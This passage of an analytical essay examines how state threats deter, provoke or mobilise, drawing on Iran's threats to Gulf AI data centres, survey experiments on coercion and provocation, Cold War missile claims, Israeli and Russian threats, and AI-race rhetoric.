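Trump did not publicly soften his position after the April video. The Next Web reports that he was still threatening Iranian civilian infrastructure on 6 April, and eWeek that he doubled down in an interview with ABC News. He may have been more cautious in private, but his public statements give no sign that the threat worked.

He sounded calmer in the autumn. In November he told CNN that a return to war was "highly unlikely" as long as negotiations progressed, and he repeated this five times. He gave that interview before Rezaei gave his, so he was not responding to Rezaei. He could have had the October threat in mind, but the midterm elections gave him a more obvious reason for caution. Republicans suffered losses that Vance blamed on the war.

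Some Americans took Rezaei's November interview as a sign that Iran had become less willing to compromise. In *Iran To Trump*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) had expected him to offer a face-saving way out of the war, but concluded that Iran had increased its demands instead. Online, Americans jokingly offered US data centres as targets, including sites in Texas, Arizona, Ohio and Louisiana. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers, disgruntled US residents send addresses* notes that Iran cannot reach American soil with the methods it has used in the Gulf.

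OpenAI made no public comment in the first days after the April video. In September it told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE, and G42 said that work on the campus was going ahead as planned. Among the other partners, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not reply to Reuters, and SoftBank declined to comment. A company with a $30 billion project under way has good reason to sound calm whatever its managers think, so the statements from OpenAI and G42 are weak evidence that the threat had no effect.

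Insurers could reveal more, because they have to price the risk. An analyst quoted by The Next Web asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* reports that higher insurance and security costs could lead companies to consider Singapore or India instead. These are predictions, not measured changes in premiums or investment. Even if premiums rose after April, the rise would be hard to attribute to the threat, because Iran had already damaged Amazon's sites.

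In its follow-up to the Rezaei interview, CNN consulted analysts who expected the Gulf to bear most of the harm from further attacks. EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán* reports a CSIS expert's view that strikes would damage the Gulf states' economies and their reputation as safe places to invest, rather than hurt the United States. This is a problem for Iran's strategy because it threatens the United States mainly with losses to other countries, which will influence Washington only if Gulf governments or American investors can turn them into political pressure.

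The threat to undersea cables has a similar weakness. Six cable systems pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but they carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth. Still, Iran has done more than make this threat in interviews. In May it suggested it would charge large technology companies for using the cables, and state-linked media threatened to disrupt traffic if the companies did not pay. In November, shipping sources reported several Iranian vessels anchored near the cable route.

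### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE made the largest documented change. On 11 September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the country was quietly revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. The original plan put the whole campus on one 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. Four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

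The first phase was expected to stay where it was, with some added protection against air attacks, and its first 200 megawatts were still due to come online in 2026. For the rest of the project, officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including military data. Three sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling were also likely. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

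Reuters' sources said that Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours. That was about a month before the April video, so the threat in the video cannot have started the review. The campus was Iran's best-known target, and Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, credits its redesign to the video, writing that it was hard to think of a clearer signal and that the builders seemed to have taken it as one.

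The video could still have influenced the redesign. It showed that Iran knew where the campus was and had singled it out, which strengthened the case for not putting all 5 gigawatts there. Ynet reported preparations for air defences around the site after the threat. But the March strikes alone would justify every measure that Reuters describes, because any large data centre in the UAE was within range of the same drones. None of the sources Reuters quoted attributed a particular change to the video. The attacks most likely caused the redesign, and the threat may have made it more urgent or affected the choice of sites.

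The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that Iran meant the March strikes to create hesitation about the Gulf's AI plans and failed, because the Gulf states intend to keep building. The redesign fits that argument reasonably well. The UAE has kept the project and its American partners but seems prepared to give up the convenience of a single campus. Dispersal would also weaken future threats of this kind, because Iran would have to find and hit many protected sites to do the damage it could once have hoped to do at one.

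## When a threat provokes the rival instead of deterring it

The UAE continued with its AI campus after Iran's attacks, but planned to make it harder to hit. A government whose project is threatened can likewise continue and protect it better, even if it believes the threat. One reason is that it may expect an attack even if it stops.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) starts from an example Schelling gave in 1966. The threat "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also understands that he won't be shot if he stops.

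A deterrent threat partly reassures the rival, who can see that the speaker is holding fire while he waits. It is harder to reassure the target of a compellent threat, because someone who is told to move back a mile also wants to know that the speaker won't then demand a second mile. Schelling thought that little except a long record of keeping such promises could prove this in advance.

In the invented example from earlier, State B loses 40 by closing its laboratory and 100 if State A attacks. Suppose B's total loss from an attack is 100 whether or not it has closed the laboratory. B sees a 50% chance of an attack if it refuses and a 10% chance if it complies. It therefore expects to lose 50 on average by refusing and 46 by complying, so it complies. Now A moves bombers forward to show that it is serious. B raises its estimate of the chance of an attack after refusal to 70%, but it also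 decides that A wants a war, and raises its estimate after compliance to 60%. B now expects to lose 70 by refusing and 76 by complying, so it refuses, even though it believes the threat more than before.

Making a threat more credible can also make the rival doubt that complying will spare it. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion* and uses it to explain why strong states get their way only about a third of the time.

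In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refused, China would take "active measures", which experts in the story took to mean harassing American forces in the East China Sea. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region. They also varied whether China had kept a bargain with Vietnam over other islands for five years or had gone back to ask for more.

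Respondents rated credibility on five-point scales. Chinese military superiority made the threat 0.40 points more credible and the assurance 0.18 points less credible. A record of restraint made the assurance 0.34 points more credible and had no detectable effect on the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Superiority reduced resistance too, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra strength could backfire against a target that already believes the threat, but they did not test this. Also, Japan stood to lose the islands, and Americans might have been more stubborn about a project of their own.

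Governments have had reason to doubt American assurances. In the 1990s the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that complying further would gain Iraq nothing, since "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Before the 2003 invasion, Washington did not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons. That year Muammar Gaddafi, by contrast, repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow, and then dismantled Libya's nuclear programme. Any government that receives a similar promise today knows that the United States intervened militarily against him in 2011.

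Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus conclude from a model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* that assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A target that trusts the speaker not to carry out the threatened attack if it complies may still refuse because it is angry, fears the next demand, or thinks it can finish the project before the attack.

### Anger and honour

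A threat gives a government a reason to give way by making resistance more dangerous, but it can also make giving way harder, because a leader who yields to open pressure looks weak and may feel insulted. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call it provocation when pressure makes the target more determined.

In a February 2016 experiment, 1,761 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk read a story about a dispute with China over American military operations in the East China Sea. A control group read only the background, while another group also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. Support for using force was 64% among those who read about the attack, compared with 40% in the control group. More of them would also accept some American military deaths (38% versus 27%) and at least a low risk of war (58% versus 42%).

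People who read about the attack also thought China's intentions were more aggressive, and that alone might have hardened their views. So the researchers wrote two more versions, in which a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes at an American one. In one version the planes almost collided, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. Since only luck separated the outcomes, the two groups held about the same views of China's strength and intentions. Even so, 58% of those who read about the collision supported force, compared with 46% of those who read about the near miss. The collision group was also more willing to bear economic losses. It was more willing to accept deaths and risk war too, but those differences could have been due to chance.

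A last group read that an American pilot had crashed in a storm on a routine patrol. They were no more determined than the control group, so a death does not provoke people unless a rival was involved in it.

This is strong evidence about killing, but it only weakly supports conclusions about threats because nobody in the experiment read a verbal threat. Dafoe and colleagues rely on history for the effect of words alone. When French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats in the 1790s, the American public was furious and took up the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". They also think the historical cases suggest that incidents provoke most when they are public, deliberate, insulting and, above all, fatal. A televised threat to bomb a data centre is public and deliberate, and many people would find it insulting, but it hasn't killed anyone.

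Some resistance may come from reactance, the psychologists' term for a dislike of being told what to do. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* (2026) traces the theory to Jack Brehm, who proposed in 1966 that people try to restore a freedom when someone threatens it, sometimes even one they did not much want. Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman (2023), in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure*, apply this to states and argue from survey experiments that reactance makes people resist coercive threats. Much of the other evidence comes from people deciding about their own lives, which is very different from a cabinet deciding whether to close a laboratory. For example, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and noted that earlier findings on how reactance affects persuasion were inconsistent.

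Outrage can also rush a government into a decision. *On Provocation* (Hall, 2017) distinguishes the outrage leaders feel, the outrage they perform and the outrage of the public. All three create strong but temporary pressure to retaliate, and people with other motives can inflame them.

Hall's case is France in July 1870. A relative of the Prussian king had withdrawn as a candidate for the Spanish throne after France objected. France's ambassador then asked the king to promise never to consent if the candidacy came up again. The king refused and declined to see him a second time. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch*, the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, edited the report of this exchange to provoke the French and released it to the newspapers. France declared war on 19 July, and lost. In an extract from his memoirs,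 also published by German History in Documents and Images, Bismarck attributes the effect to the form of the announcement, which made the refusal look final, rather than to stronger words. He had reason to advertise his cunning, but the telegrams confirm that he shortened the text.

A leader who publicises a rival's threat may find it harder to comply with it. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. They drew on two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, with evidence from China. The provocation can be exaggerated or hypothetical, so an official in the target state can invoke a foreign commentator's remark almost as effectively as a minister's.

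Other research finds little sign of provocation. Decades of American polling show that support for a war falls as casualties mount, and that the first few deaths reduce it the most. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, respondents conceded more when China looked stronger, so any anger at the more credible threat was too weak to outweigh the fear of it. Anger may be strongest just after an incident, before people have felt the consequences of acting on it. The provocation experiment can't show whether anger fades, because it recorded what people thought straight after reading the story.

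### Fear of the next demand

Even a government that isn't angry may refuse to comply with a threat, because it expects one concession to bring another demand. Todd Sechser, who compiled the dataset described in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), has argued that this explains why strong states often fail to coerce weak ones. The weak state resists, and may fight a war it will lose, to gain a reputation for toughness that discourages later demands.

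Cebul and colleagues summarise a later study in which Sechser found that targets resisted more when the challenger was close by, had attacked them before, or could easily send forces abroad. These conditions ought to make a threat more frightening, but they also make further demands more likely, which seems to have mattered more. Sechser acknowledged that his data could not prove that targets resisted because they doubted the challenger's assurances.

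Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which the target expects the challenger to keep pushing whatever the target does, so it holds on to what it has without hoping to discourage anyone. The two accounts call for different remedies. A target guarding its reputation might yield in private, where other potential challengers would not find out. A target that expects endless demands gains little from privacy and needs evidence that this challenger will stop once he gets what he asked for.

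Their own experiment supports the general idea but doesn't show which account is right. To measure whether respondents believed the assurance, they asked whether China would still contest the American military presence later if it got the islands. Respondents who doubted the assurance were therefore predicting further challenges from China, and those who read that China had kept its bargain with Vietnam were less likely to expect them.

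This fear should be greatest when complying would weaken the target. Giving up a small island leaves a country about as strong as before, but closing its most advanced weapons laboratory leaves it less able to resist the next demand. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the challenger cannot credibly promise to leave the target alone once it is weaker.

### Hiding, hardening and hurrying

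A threat of preventive attack gives the target a reason to hurry, because the project is in danger until the target has finished it, hidden it, or protected it well enough to withstand an attack. A government can respond calmly by moving equipment underground, dividing the work among several sites, or paying for night shifts. A public threat also gives the target time to take these steps.

Dafoe and colleagues cite Trager's argument that a state which learns of a conflict of interest, even from a polite private message, may arm, find new allies or strike first. The effects of a threat can also outlast the crisis. In 1849 Russia sent troops to help Austria put down a revolt in Hungary. Austria then threatened Russia during the Crimean War, and Russia gave way. When France and Sardinia fought Austria in 1859, Russia did not come to Austria's aid. *Long-Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy*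 (Trager 2012) compares nearly identical situations before and after the Austrian ultimatums to separate their effect from that of other changes.

Nikita Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles are a partial test of whether threats make a rival hurry. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik that October. Over the next few years Khrushchev boasted that his country was mass-producing missiles. In November 1959 he told journalists that one factory had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He wanted to look strong enough to get his way over Berlin. But the first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous and slow to fuel, and the country had only a handful of launch pads for it.

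Many Americans believed him. Democrats such as Senator Stuart Symington accused President Dwight Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Eisenhower had doubts, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. But he did not want to reveal the flights, and they had not covered enough territory to settle the question.

Khrushchev's threats helped to widen the Soviet inferiority he was trying to conceal, because the United States responded by speeding up its missile programmes and making its forces harder to destroy. The navy sped up its Polaris missile, which first went on patrol in November 1960 aboard a submarine that Soviet forces would struggle to find. The air force developed the Minuteman missile for underground silos and kept more bombers ready to take off at short notice. In 1961 Kennedy expanded both missile programmes.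 That September, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. In October the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

It is hard to say how much Khrushchev's words contributed to the American missile build-up. Sputnik was alarming on its own. The American armed services wanted more missiles anyway, and the build-up continued after officials knew there was no missile gap, eventually reaching 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev was also advertising his weapons, and did not offer to spare the United States if it stopped building its own. But people found his claims credible, which gave American supporters of a build-up an argument that Eisenhower could not easily disprove in public.

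### When the target should hurry

The table adds a third option to the laboratory example. Besides stopping or carrying on as before, B can hurry and protect the laboratory. If it does, it loses 10 in money and mistakes, plus 100 if A attacks in time. The losses from closing the laboratory and from being attacked are unchanged. B estimates the probabilities itself and picks the option with the smallest average loss.

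| B's situation | Chance of attack if B carries on / hurries / stops | Average loss if B carries on / hurries / stops | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the threat and trusts the assurance | 80% / 60% / 5% | 80 / 70 / 43 | Stop |
| Believes the threat and distrusts the assurance | 80% / 60% / 60% | 80 / 70 / 76 | Hurry |
| Trusts the assurance and has nearly finished | 50% / 20% / 5% | 50 / 30 / 43 | Hurry |
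| Doubts the threat | 20% / 15% / 5% | 20 / 25 / 43 | Carry on |

B believes the threat equally in the top two rows, but hurries in the second only because it doesn't trust A to leave it alone after it stops. When the laboratory is nearly finished, B hurries even though it trusts A completely. If B trusts the assurance, then with these costs it prefers hurrying to stopping whenever hurrying would bring the chance of an attack below 33%. If B distrusts the assurance as much as in the second row, the threshold rises to 66%.

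Pride can also change B's choice. If giving way in public added a loss of 30 from humiliation, B would lose 73 by stopping in the top row, and would hurry instead. But hurrying is dangerous if A can see it. Suppose that in the second row A noticed the digging, and B's chance of being attacked while hurrying rose to 80%. B would then lose 90 by hurrying and would do better to stop, so B has a strong reason to dig in secret. States racing to build powerful AI would face similar choices, with less agreement about how close anyone was to finishing.

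### What a speaker can do about it

Making a threat less provocative may also make it less convincing. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) uses a model to show that provocation can make signals of resolve more credible. An angered rival is harder to coerce, and a bluffer has more reason to avoid that risk than a speaker who is willing to fight.

The speaker can narrow the condition attached to the threat. "Do not test this weapon" lets a rival keep much more than "abandon your programme" does, and it is easier to see whether the rival has complied. Others can also hold the speaker to that condition if he later demands more. But he has to tolerate everything just short of a test, and the rival may go that far. He also has less room to back down, since American survey respondents punished a president more for dropping a specific threat than for dropping a vague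 one.

The speaker can also offer the rival a way to comply without humiliation, such as a concession in return or a joint inspection that lets both governments claim success. An apology can serve the same purpose after an incident the speaker did not intend. Dafoe and colleagues list several cases in which a public and costly apology eased tension, including the one after the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats. But a concession may look like weakness to the speaker's own supporters, and a rival that can call its retreat a free choice can also deny having promised anything.

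In a private message after the public threat, the speaker can explain exactly what would satisfy him and repeat that he will not attack if the rival complies. This makes yielding easier, for the reasons Kurizaki gives, but some of the humiliation remains because the original demand is already public. The rival may not know whether to believe the private message or the public threat, particularly if the speaker is still making fierce speeches. If the message leaks, the speaker's public will learn that he was offering terms while threatening to bomb, and the rival's public will learn that its government was listening.

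## Threats made for the home audience

A leader who is privately offering a rival terms may keep making fierce speeches because the speeches are useful at home. Mobilisation here means using a threat to win support, raise money or strengthen discipline on the speaker's own side, not calling up troops. The speaker can gain from it even if the rival ignores the threat or never hears it.

### What a threat can do at home

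A threat can rally support. People who feel endangered by a foreign enemy often want to back their government, and a leader who threatens the enemy reminds them of the danger while presenting himself as the person dealing with it. But the leader doesn't always benefit. Researchers in Japan made a group of respondents angrier at China, but that group rated the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, no higher than a control group did.

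A threat can also help a leader get money or powers from a legislature. In October 2002 President George W. Bush was publicly threatening Iraq with war when he asked Congress for authority to use force. He argued that a vote in favour would show the United Nations and Iraq that the United States spoke with one voice. With an election less than a month away, his supporters could therefore accuse anyone who voted no of weakening the threat. Congress gave him the authority, which also made the threat more believable abroad.

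Leaders can use the same argument against critics at home. If critics say that an attack would be a disaster, the rival may decide that it will never come. The leader can then ask them to be quiet for the sake of deterrence, without having to show that the policy is wise.

Hardliners in the leader's party or army may want a war that he would rather avoid. Tough words can satisfy them for a while and do much less harm than a war would. This works only if the hardliners value firmness for its own sake or believe that action is coming, and those who expect action will eventually ask when it will happen.

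Finally, a threat can press allies to act so that the speaker does not have to. An ally that a war would harm may take steps it would otherwise avoid, such as imposing sanctions on the rival, to prevent one. It will do this only if it thinks the speaker might attack, so such a threat needs credibility as much as a deterrent threat does.

One statement can serve several of these purposes. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* considers why authoritarian governments sometimes play up dangerous crises in their own media, and criticises foreign policy analysts for treating complementary explanations as if only one could be right.

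### How Chinese respondents judged tough talk

Leaders can substitute tough words for action only if people approve of the words even when no action follows. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, tested whether people in China do, using two survey experiments. One described an imaginary crisis. The other reminded some respondents, but not others, of real recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. In both, they measured how much respondents approved of their government's performance.

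Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. This is close to the audience cost that Tomz and others measured in the United States. But respondents approved of vague threats that came to nothing, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster. A Chinese leader can therefore gain approval by sounding tough and doing nothing, as long as he doesn't specify what he will do.

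Messages that justified restraint now by pointing to success later also raised approval, as did messages that dwelt on China's history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers. The surveys ran from October 2015 to March 2016, according to *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss, 2016), which calls this history the "national humiliation" of the 1840s to the 1940s.

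Random assignment makes the contrast between explicit threats and bluster fairly convincing. Some respondents may have been afraid to criticise their government, but that fear should have been about equally common in every group, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. The samples consisted of internet users, who may be more nationalistic or better informed than other Chinese people. Survey experiments with another 5,375 Chinese adults also found substantial disapproval of empty threats, mostly among people who worried about China's international reputation.

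The benefits of bluster may not last. In parallel research, Weiss and Dafoe found that disapproval rose when they reminded respondents that the United States had flown B-52 bombers through China's declared air zone and ignored Chinese warnings about reconnaissance flights. Their surveys were running when American warships patrolled the South China Sea on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016, and approval of the government dipped after each patrol. Only the timing links the dips to the patrols, but they suggest that people notice when a foreign power defies a warning.

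Propaganda can also raise expectations that a government then can't meet. About 60% of survey respondents expected an international court to settle China's territorial disputes wholly or partly in its favor, and 20% expected China to lose. In July 2016 a tribunal rejected China's broad claims in the South China Sea. The government had already spent months denying that the tribunal had any authority, which Weiss thinks may have been meant to lessen public disappointment.

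Leaders can make a retreat more acceptable at home, but pointing to a foreign threat does not seem to help. In another experiment in China in 2015, respondents approved more of a leader who made concessions if he also switched to economic sanctions, accepted United Nations mediation, invoked China's peaceful identity or cited the cost of conflict to development. Of the approaches tested, only backing down in the face of American military threats did not raise approval.

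### Why a gain at home weakens the threat abroad

The rival knows that a leader may gain at home from making a threat, so it takes the threat less seriously. In the invented example from earlier, State A threatens to bomb State B's laboratory. An irresolute A gains 50 if B complies and loses 10 at home if B resists and A backs down. B resists 83% of the time, the rate at which an irresolute A does equally well on average by threatening or keeping quiet.

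Suppose that A's leader also gains *m* at home by making the threat, whatever happens next. If B resists with probability *r*, an irresolute A is indifferent when *m* + 50(1 − *r*) = 10*r*, which gives *r* = (50 + *m*)/60. With a gain of 5, B resists 92% of the time. With a gain above 10, an irresolute A comes out ahead even if B always resists, because the gain at home exceeds the 10 lost to later embarrassment. Every A then makes the threat. B learns nothing from it, so B still puts the chance that A is resolute at 30% and resists.

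The kind of bluster that Chinese respondents liked resembles this last case, since the leader gains at once and loses little by doing nothing. An explicit threat still carries a penalty if the leader doesn't act, so a rival has reason to take it more seriously. But the rival has to estimate both the gain and the penalty from abroad, and real cases show that this is hard.

### Israeli talk of striking Iran, 2009–2012

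Benjamin Netanyahu became Israel's prime minister in March 2009. Over the next four years, he and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, repeatedly suggested that Israel might preventively bomb Iran's nuclear sites if nobody else stopped the programme. Israel did not attack the programme on a large scale until June 2025.

Netanyahu aimed much of this talk at allies. In September 2012 he said publicly that governments which refused to set a red line for Iran had no moral right to put a red light in front of Israel. Later that month he held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He said Iran must not finish enriching the uranium it would need for the last step to a weapon.

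Israel's allies did impose much heavier sanctions. The Security Council tightened its measures in June 2010. In December 2011 the US Senate voted 100–0 to penalise foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and in January 2012 the European Union agreed to stop buying Iranian oil. That month the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, argued that those who resisted stronger sanctions would be responsible for the risk of war. The prospect of an attack was part of the European debate, but it may not have decided the outcome. These governments also had another reason to act, because United Nations inspectors had published evidence of past Iranian weapons research in November 2011.

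The talk did not persuade most Israelis that their country should attack alone. In a poll that Shibley Telhami of the University of Maryland commissioned in February 2012, 19% of Israelis favoured a strike even without American support, 42% favoured one only with that support, and 34% opposed any strike. The talk also did not silence critics. Meir Dagan, who had recently retired as head of the Mossad intelligence service, ridiculed the idea of an attack in 2011. Members of the government complained that he was harming Israel's deterrence, but Yuval Diskin, a former head of the domestic security service, joined the criticism the following year.

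Netanyahu called an early election less than two weeks after his speech at the United Nations, so he may have had voters in mind. But national leaders gather there every September, so the timing is weak evidence of that. If he hoped to win seats, the speech did not visibly help. His party and its electoral partner fell from 42 seats to 31 in the January 2013 election.

The effect on Iran is also uncertain. Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the amount it would have needed for a bomb, and Netanyahu's supporters credited the red line with this. But in August 2012, before the speech, inspectors had reported that Iran was converting part of the stock into material for reactor fuel.

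There is also evidence that Israel seriously considered attacking Iran. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to attack in 2010, 2011 and 2012. By his account, the chief of staff said in 2010 that the army was not ready, two senior ministers withheld their support in 2011, and a joint exercise with American forces interfered in 2012. Barak had reason to make himself look decisive. But Ehud Olmert, a former prime minister who opposed the plan, complained separately that the preparations had cost 11 billion shekels, about $3 billion. American officials would have taken a serious risk if they had dismissed the threats as meant only to influence allies and voters.

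### Russian nuclear statements since 2022

When Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. That September he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was "not a bluff". In the same address he announced a call-up of reservists and accused the West of wanting to destroy Russia. He was giving Russians a reason to accept the call-up and foreign governments a reason to stay out of the war.

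Many of the fiercest statements since then have come from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. He cannot order a nuclear strike. According to the Romanian article *Kremlinul s-a sucit*, Russia's ambassador in London, Andrei Kelin, told the BBC that Medvedev speaks as a private person, not for the government. The Kremlin can therefore let his threats circulate and still disown them.

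Medvedev has kept up the warnings. On 2 November 2024 he said that the United States would be seriously mistaken to think Russia would not use nuclear weapons if its existence were at stake, according to Enikos.gr's *Μεντβέντεφ*. Later that month Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine that allows a nuclear response to some conventional attacks. In April 2025 Medvedev said that the risk of nuclear conflict was at its highest ever, Refresher's *Medvedev varuje* reports.

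On 23 November 2026 he published an article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*. NDTV Profit's *Russia's Nuclear Warning* (2026) quotes him as writing that "massive use of non-nuclear means that cause catastrophes" makes a preventive nuclear attack possible. An attack after such a catastrophe would be retaliation. He also said that secret Western deliveries of nuclear weapons to Ukraine could force Russia to strike first, which would be preventive in the usual sense. He claimed that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike, but that there was no direct need yet and that Putin would decide. If those situations already exist and Russia hasn't struck, a foreign official can't tell what would set off an attack.

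The timing of Medvedev's threat is equally hard to interpret. Vesti.bg's *Медведев заплаши с „превантивен ядрен удар“* (2026) notes that only days earlier, on 19 November, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping had jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Medvedev may have been reassuring Russian hardliners that the declaration changed nothing, or he may have written the article weeks before the summit.

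In December Medvedev went further, saying that Russia could use nuclear weapons first against Britain, France and Germany without suffering retaliation, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Медведев сплаши Макрон и Бърнам. Остра заплаха към Франция и Великобритания*. He was reacting to an unverified transcript of a call in which the French president and the British prime minister supposedly discussed a naval blockade of Russia. The quoted words contain no demand, so they are closer to a boast than a threat, although a European official could infer that Russia did not want a blockade.

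The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reads the November article as part of a deliberate campaign. According to OBOZ.UA's *"Сигнал" для Заходу* (2026), the institute believes the Kremlin regularly uses Medvedev to send provocative messages to both Russian and foreign audiences. It thinks these messages are meant to frighten Western publics and politicians and to reduce support for Ukraine. The institute found no sign of real preparation for a nuclear attack, and noted that years of Ukrainian strikes inside Russia had not made such an attack more likely.

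Western governments were probably most worried in the autumn of 2022. American intelligence had picked up discussions among senior Russian officers about when and how they might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and Washington sent Moscow private warnings. As in the Berlin crisis, other evidence alarmed officials more than speeches did. The speeches may still have slowed military aid, since American officials often cited the danger of escalation as a reason for withholding longer-range missiles, though the United States later supplied them.

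Repetition seems to have weakened the threats' effect. In September 2024 Russian officials told the *Washington Post* that the nuclear threats no longer frightened anyone. Medvedev complained that month that Western leaders believe Russians talk a lot about responding with weapons of mass destruction but do nothing (Magyar Nemzet, *Medvegyev*, 2024).

Less evidence exists on how the threats affect Russians. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found in June 2024 that 34% thought using nuclear weapons in the war could be justified, up from 29% in April 2023. Official talk may have made the idea more familiar, but so may the war itself, and people in wartime Russia do not always tell pollsters what they think. No published evidence shows whether the threats have kept hardliners content.

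### The AI "race"

Politicians and companies also mobilise people by talking about an AI race, which is different from making a threat. "America must win" sets a goal against a rival, but it doesn't describe a harm that will follow if the rival does something, and China could comply only by losing the race.

Concern about such talk predates today's AI systems. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners on safety. The description can be harmful even when it is false, because a country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start racing.

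By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the existing race is mainly between American companies.

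American advocates have used the story of an AI race with China in the same ways that leaders use threats. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the armed forces, cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival. A legislator who wants a safety rule then has to prove that it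 will not help China.

Official statements from the United States and China differ in tone. In September 2026, as calls for a slowdown were growing in the United States, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the country was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Earlier that year, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence.

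The contrast supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view but does not prove it, because a government racing in secret would have good reason to publish modest plans. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does and says in public. Transformer adds that China has made no concerted effort to centralise its computing power, which a state-led project on that scale would need. That is better evidence than the wording of a plan, though China's approach could change quickly.

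Usefulness at home also doesn't show that the speakers are insincere. Axios reported in January 2025 that officials around President Joe Biden were even blunter about beating China in private than in public, which suggests that they meant what they said. The Trump administration's actions are less consistent with its words. It has allowed Nvidia to sell the powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race might avoid.

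Race talk reaches the rival too. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one person's remark, but the effect it describes is plausible. Race talk can also make later threats easier to believe. If American leaders say that second place would be a catastrophe, a Chinese reader may think them more likely to sabotage a Chinese project to avoid coming second.

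### Telling mobilisation from deterrence

A foreign official can look for the following signs in a threat. They are rules of thumb drawn from the cases above, and no researcher has tested them as a set.

| Mark | Suggests mobilisation | Suggests deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Language and channel | Party rally, domestic television, the speaker's own language only | Foreign broadcaster, translated text, diplomatic note |
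| Precision of the condition | "Grave consequences" for "provocations" | A named act that both sides would recognise |
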